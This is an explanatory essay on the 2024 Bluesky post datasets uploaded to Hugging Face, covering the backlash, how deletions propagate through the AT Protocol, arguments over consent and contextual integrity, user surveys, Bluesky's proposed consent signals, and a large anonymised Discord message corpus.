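On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million Bluesky posts to the company's site. He recommended them for machine learning experiments in his announcement there. The dataset included each post's text, time and author, and showed which posts were replies.

Hundreds of angry users replied, according to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Van Strien removed the data on 27 November, as Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports. He apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

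Other people soon uploaded datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts without hiding who had written them. The largest came with a mock dialogue telling people not to post anything they didn't want recorded. 404 Media found at least six more datasets. Reading 298 million posts through X's interface would cost about $1.5 million.

In *2 Million Bluesky Posts*, Dale describes adding language labels with GlotLID, one of the tools that Ojo and colleagues found less accurate on tweets than on formal text. A developer who used the labels to select posts in one language would probably have missed some casual posts.

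### How posts reach a copy, and why deletions may not

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of rules that lets independent servers exchange public posts. AT Protocol's *Sync* describes the live stream of changes, known as the firehose. If Ana asks about her bus on Bluesky, her question reaches a dataset as follows:

1. The server that hosts Ana's account adds the post to her collection of public records and sends out a "create" message.
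2. A relay combines the messages from many servers into one stream.
3. A developer's program reads the stream and saves Ana's post. When Ben answers, it saves his reply too, along with the link to her question.
4. If Ana deletes her question, her server sends a "delete" message identifying the post. The program has to find its own copy and remove it.

A program that stays connected can keep its copy up to date. But a dataset on Hugging Face is a fixed file, so Ana's post stays in it unless the maker uploads a corrected version. Even then, people who have already downloaded the file keep the old one.

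The protocol's documentation says that anyone who runs a public copy should apply deletions within seconds or minutes. It also says that people generally shouldn't redistribute fixed copies in bulk, but nothing in the stream enforces either guideline.

Collecting old posts has become easier since van Strien's upload. In August 2026 Bluesky (2026) introduced a compressed archive of the whole network, which developers can download with a key. The live stream still needs no login. According to Bluesky's *Network Replay with Jetstream*, the company periodically removes deleted records from the archive, but developers must apply deletions to their own copies. Account deletions arrive as a separate kind of message, so a program that looks only for deleted posts would keep everything written by someone who had closed her account.

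Bluesky has also given a $20,000 grant to Hubble, an independent copy of the network's public records. In *Introducing Hubble*, fig (2026) promises to remove deleted posts and accounts and to store the network's current state rather than its history. A full copy can therefore reflect deletions as long as someone maintains it.

### The case for open datasets

Supporters of open collection argue that people who post on Bluesky have chosen to publish. Anyone can read their posts without an account, and historians, linguists and journalists study published material as part of their work. Requiring permission from every author would rule out most large studies of public debate, including those that powerful people would prefer not to see. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, points out that automated collection helps reporters investigate discrimination and lets archives preserve web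 pages.

They also argue that closing public data strengthens the largest companies. Meta already has Instagram's comments, xAI has X's posts, and Google and OpenAI can afford Reddit's licences. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that powerful firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements while less information remains openly available. They also worry that AI companies take from the web without giving enough back.

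Another advantage of an open dataset is that outsiders can inspect it. Bluesky's users could object to van Strien's collection because he had published it under his own name. A company that saved the same posts privately would have faced no protest. If public criticism discourages only the people who disclose what they collect, AI training may remain just as extensive but become harder to examine.

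### The case for asking first

The objectors mainly argue that people who write for readers haven't agreed to let their writing train a model. Ana wants her neighbours to answer a question, while a developer wants examples that teach a program to imitate such exchanges, perhaps for a commercial product, and Ana gains nothing from that. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, on the withdrawn dataset's forum page, tobiasdrundridge made no legal complaint but disliked being "treated like a resource".

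On this view, easy access to posts does not justify collecting them. People can overhear a conversation in a park, but most would object if someone recorded every conversation there and published the recordings with the speakers' names. The fact that other companies already collect posts does not justify it either, since a common practice can be wrong. Van Strien could have invited volunteers, and he wrote in the same discussion that letting people decide could be valuable.

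Prior consent matters even more because, as with Reddit, deleting a post doesn't undo any training already done on it. Ana also can't weigh the possible uses when she posts, because developers may not have thought of them yet.

The larger datasets that followed show that protest can't reliably keep public posts out of a corpus, but they don't show that those uploads were acceptable. The argument about large companies is also weaker for Bluesky than for X or Instagram, where small teams have trouble getting data. After van Strien withdrew his file, researchers could still collect Bluesky posts from the stream themselves. The withdrawal made their work somewhat less convenient, while publication had exposed a million posts with their authors' identities.

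The demand for individual consent is harder to defend when a study publishes only totals. One participant in the discussion suggested measuring how often people add text descriptions to images for blind users. Such a study needs many posts, but it doesn't have to publish any of them or train a model to imitate their authors.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a way to compare these uses. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not to tell her employer, a difference that labeling the information "private" or "public" doesn't capture.

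The theory describes each flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and conditions of transmission. Ana's question would change settings like this:

| | On Bluesky | In a downloadable dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana | The dataset's maker |
| Recipient | Neighbours and other readers | Anyone who wants the data, including model developers |
| Information | A question about a bus | The same question, possibly beside years of her other posts |
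| Conditions | She can delete it from the platform | Downloaded copies remain after she deletes it |

Breaking an established norm counts against a new flow of information, but the flow may still be justified if it serves important interests or the setting's own purposes better than the old one. A study that helped Bluesky remove threats might meet this test, even if users hadn't expected it. Training a general chatbot would be harder to justify by the purposes of a place where people talk to each other.

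The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. Developers may see Bluesky as a shared source of data, while other users see it as a place for conversation. In *Ethical issue(s)*, jessthebp reported Dale's dataset as content published without consent. Someone replied that users had agreed to public sharing over the protocol, and another asked where the terms covered sharing on Hugging Face.

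Bluesky's current terms of service don't answer that question directly. Users keep ownership of their content and give the company a limited licence, but the terms also warn that Bluesky doesn't control how others use posts. NetLab UFRJ's *Bluesky*, an assessment of the platform's openness to researchers, found no specific terms for using the platform's interface. Bluesky's developer guidelines require services to have a way of deleting content on request, but people in the dispute disagreed about whether a dataset counts as a service.

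European privacy law doesn't treat public posts as free for any use. Neil Brown, a lawyer who specialises in the GDPR, told 404 Media that making personal data public doesn't make it "fair game". He added that processing Europeans' data doesn't by itself bring a collector under the law, because where the collector is based and how it handles the data also matter.

### What users knew and wanted

Most survey evidence on how people expect their posts to be used concerns research rather than chatbots. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for a study published in 2018, and 62% didn't know that researchers sometimes used tweets (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, since the average participant had posted about 2,000 tweets.

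The University of Kentucky reports that most participants thought researchers should ask permission, and wrongly believed that failing to ask broke Twitter's terms. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research and what it was about, which fits the theory of contextual integrity better than a simple preference for or against research. The findings also weaken the claim that people who post publicly have knowingly agreed to have their posts collected.

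In a newer survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry. They asked both groups whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data, including social media posts, without explicit consent.

| Group | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 4% |
| Practitioners | 64% | 31% |

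Even among practitioners, opponents outnumbered supporters by two to one. But Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages may not hold for the whole population. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more willing to answer. Still, noyb's survey of German users found similarly low support.

The protests on Bluesky don't mean that its users reject every use of AI. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network of independent servers, about seven uses of generative AI, such as correcting grammar or summarising a feed. Participants set different conditions for different uses, and the same person could accept one use and reject another. None of the seven uses involved training on posts,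 and 12 of the 20 participants had technical experience with the platforms, so the interviews can't show how most users feel about datasets.

### A preference that programs can read

After the protests, Bluesky said it wanted to let users tell outside developers whether they consented. In March 2025 it proposed "user intents", a public record attached to each account. Users could allow or refuse four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving and connections to other social networks. If they made no choice, the setting would remain undefined.

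The proposal resembles robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to avoid certain pages. A developer's program would read Ana's record before keeping her posts. According to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, Bluesky described the signal as having "ethical weight" but no legal force. Molly White, a technology writer, called the proposal good but warned that it relies on collectors to obey the signal. Some AI companies have already ignored robots.txt.

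How developers treat an undefined setting could matter more than the choices people make. Suppose 5% of users allow training, 5% refuse and 90% never open the setting. If all users post equally and reply to one another regardless of their choices, a developer could keep:

| Treatment of undefined settings | Posts | Pairs by two people |
|---|---|---|
| As permission | 95% | 90.25% |
| As refusal | 5% | 0.25% |

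The proposal only makes users' explicit answers easier to find, so data collectors would still have to decide how to treat silence. They could keep nearly all the conversations by treating it as permission, but that would include those of people who had never heard of the setting. Treating silence as refusal would respect the objectors' view but leave one pair in 400.

The proposal also groups different AI uses together. A developer who posts as ngerakines designed a more detailed version that distinguishes between training, looking up posts to answer a question, generating content from someone's posts, and building a search index. A user could refuse training in general but allow it for one university, without changing their other choices.

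These plans had made limited progress by spring 2026. Developers had built a demonstration tool, but ngerakines still described user intents as a proposal in April. Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) doesn't mention the proposal. The roadmap prioritizes "permissioned data", which would let people share non-public records with chosen recipients. Access controls would protect those records from strangers better than a request could, but wouldn't protect posts that people want everyone to read.

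### Removal requests and missing names

If Ana finds her posts in a dataset, she can ask its maker to remove them. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint about van Strien's dataset, tigeryfan said that the dataset gave people no way to opt out. Van Strien closed the complaint after removing everything. If different people had put Ana's posts in several datasets, she would have to find each one and hope that its maker answered, and she might never learn of a private copy.

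Removing usernames reduces casual exposure, but a search for the exact words of a public post can lead back to its author. In 2018 John Ayers and colleagues searched for tweets quoted in medical research papers and found the author 84% of the time. A researcher who wants to quote a sensitive post can paraphrase it, then search for the new wording to check that it doesn't lead to the original.

Paraphrasing can hide who wrote a few quotations, but a training corpus needs the original wording. A program could match many posts in an anonymous dataset at once by searching for their text in Bluesky's full archive. A distinctive sentence might match only one account, though a short message such as "good morning" would match thousands. Deleted posts would be harder to identify because Bluesky removes them from its archive, but someone with an older copy could still find them.

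Removing names can also make later deletion requests harder to fulfil, since the maker may no longer know which posts are Ana's. Keeping a private list that links names to labels solves this, but the list could identify everyone if it leaked. 404 Media contrasts the named datasets with an earlier research collection of 235 million Bluesky posts, whose makers anonymised the data and explained how people could ask to be excluded.

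### Two billion messages from Discord

A dataset from Discord, an app built around group chats called servers, is almost seven times as large as the biggest of those Bluesky datasets. In *Discord Unveiled*, Evangelista, Porfírio and colleagues (2025) present 2.05 billion messages that 4.74 million users sent in 3,167 public servers between 2015 and 2024. They collected the messages through Discord's API and anonymised them before release. The servers make up about 10% of those listed in Discovery, Discord's public directory.

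The messages are closer to casual chat than most Telegram channel posts, because ordinary members write them to each other. But the collection covers only a tenth of the servers in the directory, which itself leaves out private servers. Discord's developer policy also forbids training AI models on message content without the company's permission, so API access alone doesn't permit using the collection to build a chatbot.

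Discord users may also have had less reason than Bluesky users to expect their messages to circulate widely. Search engines don't normally index Discord messages, and a server can feel private even when anyone can join. In terms of contextual integrity, publishing years of a server's conversations as a file changes their audience and how long they remain available.

Anonymisation gives these users some protection that the named Bluesky datasets lacked. But a useful conversational corpus has to show which messages come from the same speaker. As with Telegram, using one label for Ana throughout the collection would link all her messages, and the collection averages about 430 messages per user. Giving her a new label in each conversation would show which turns are hers and make a profile of her harder to assemble, although the messages themselves could still identify her.
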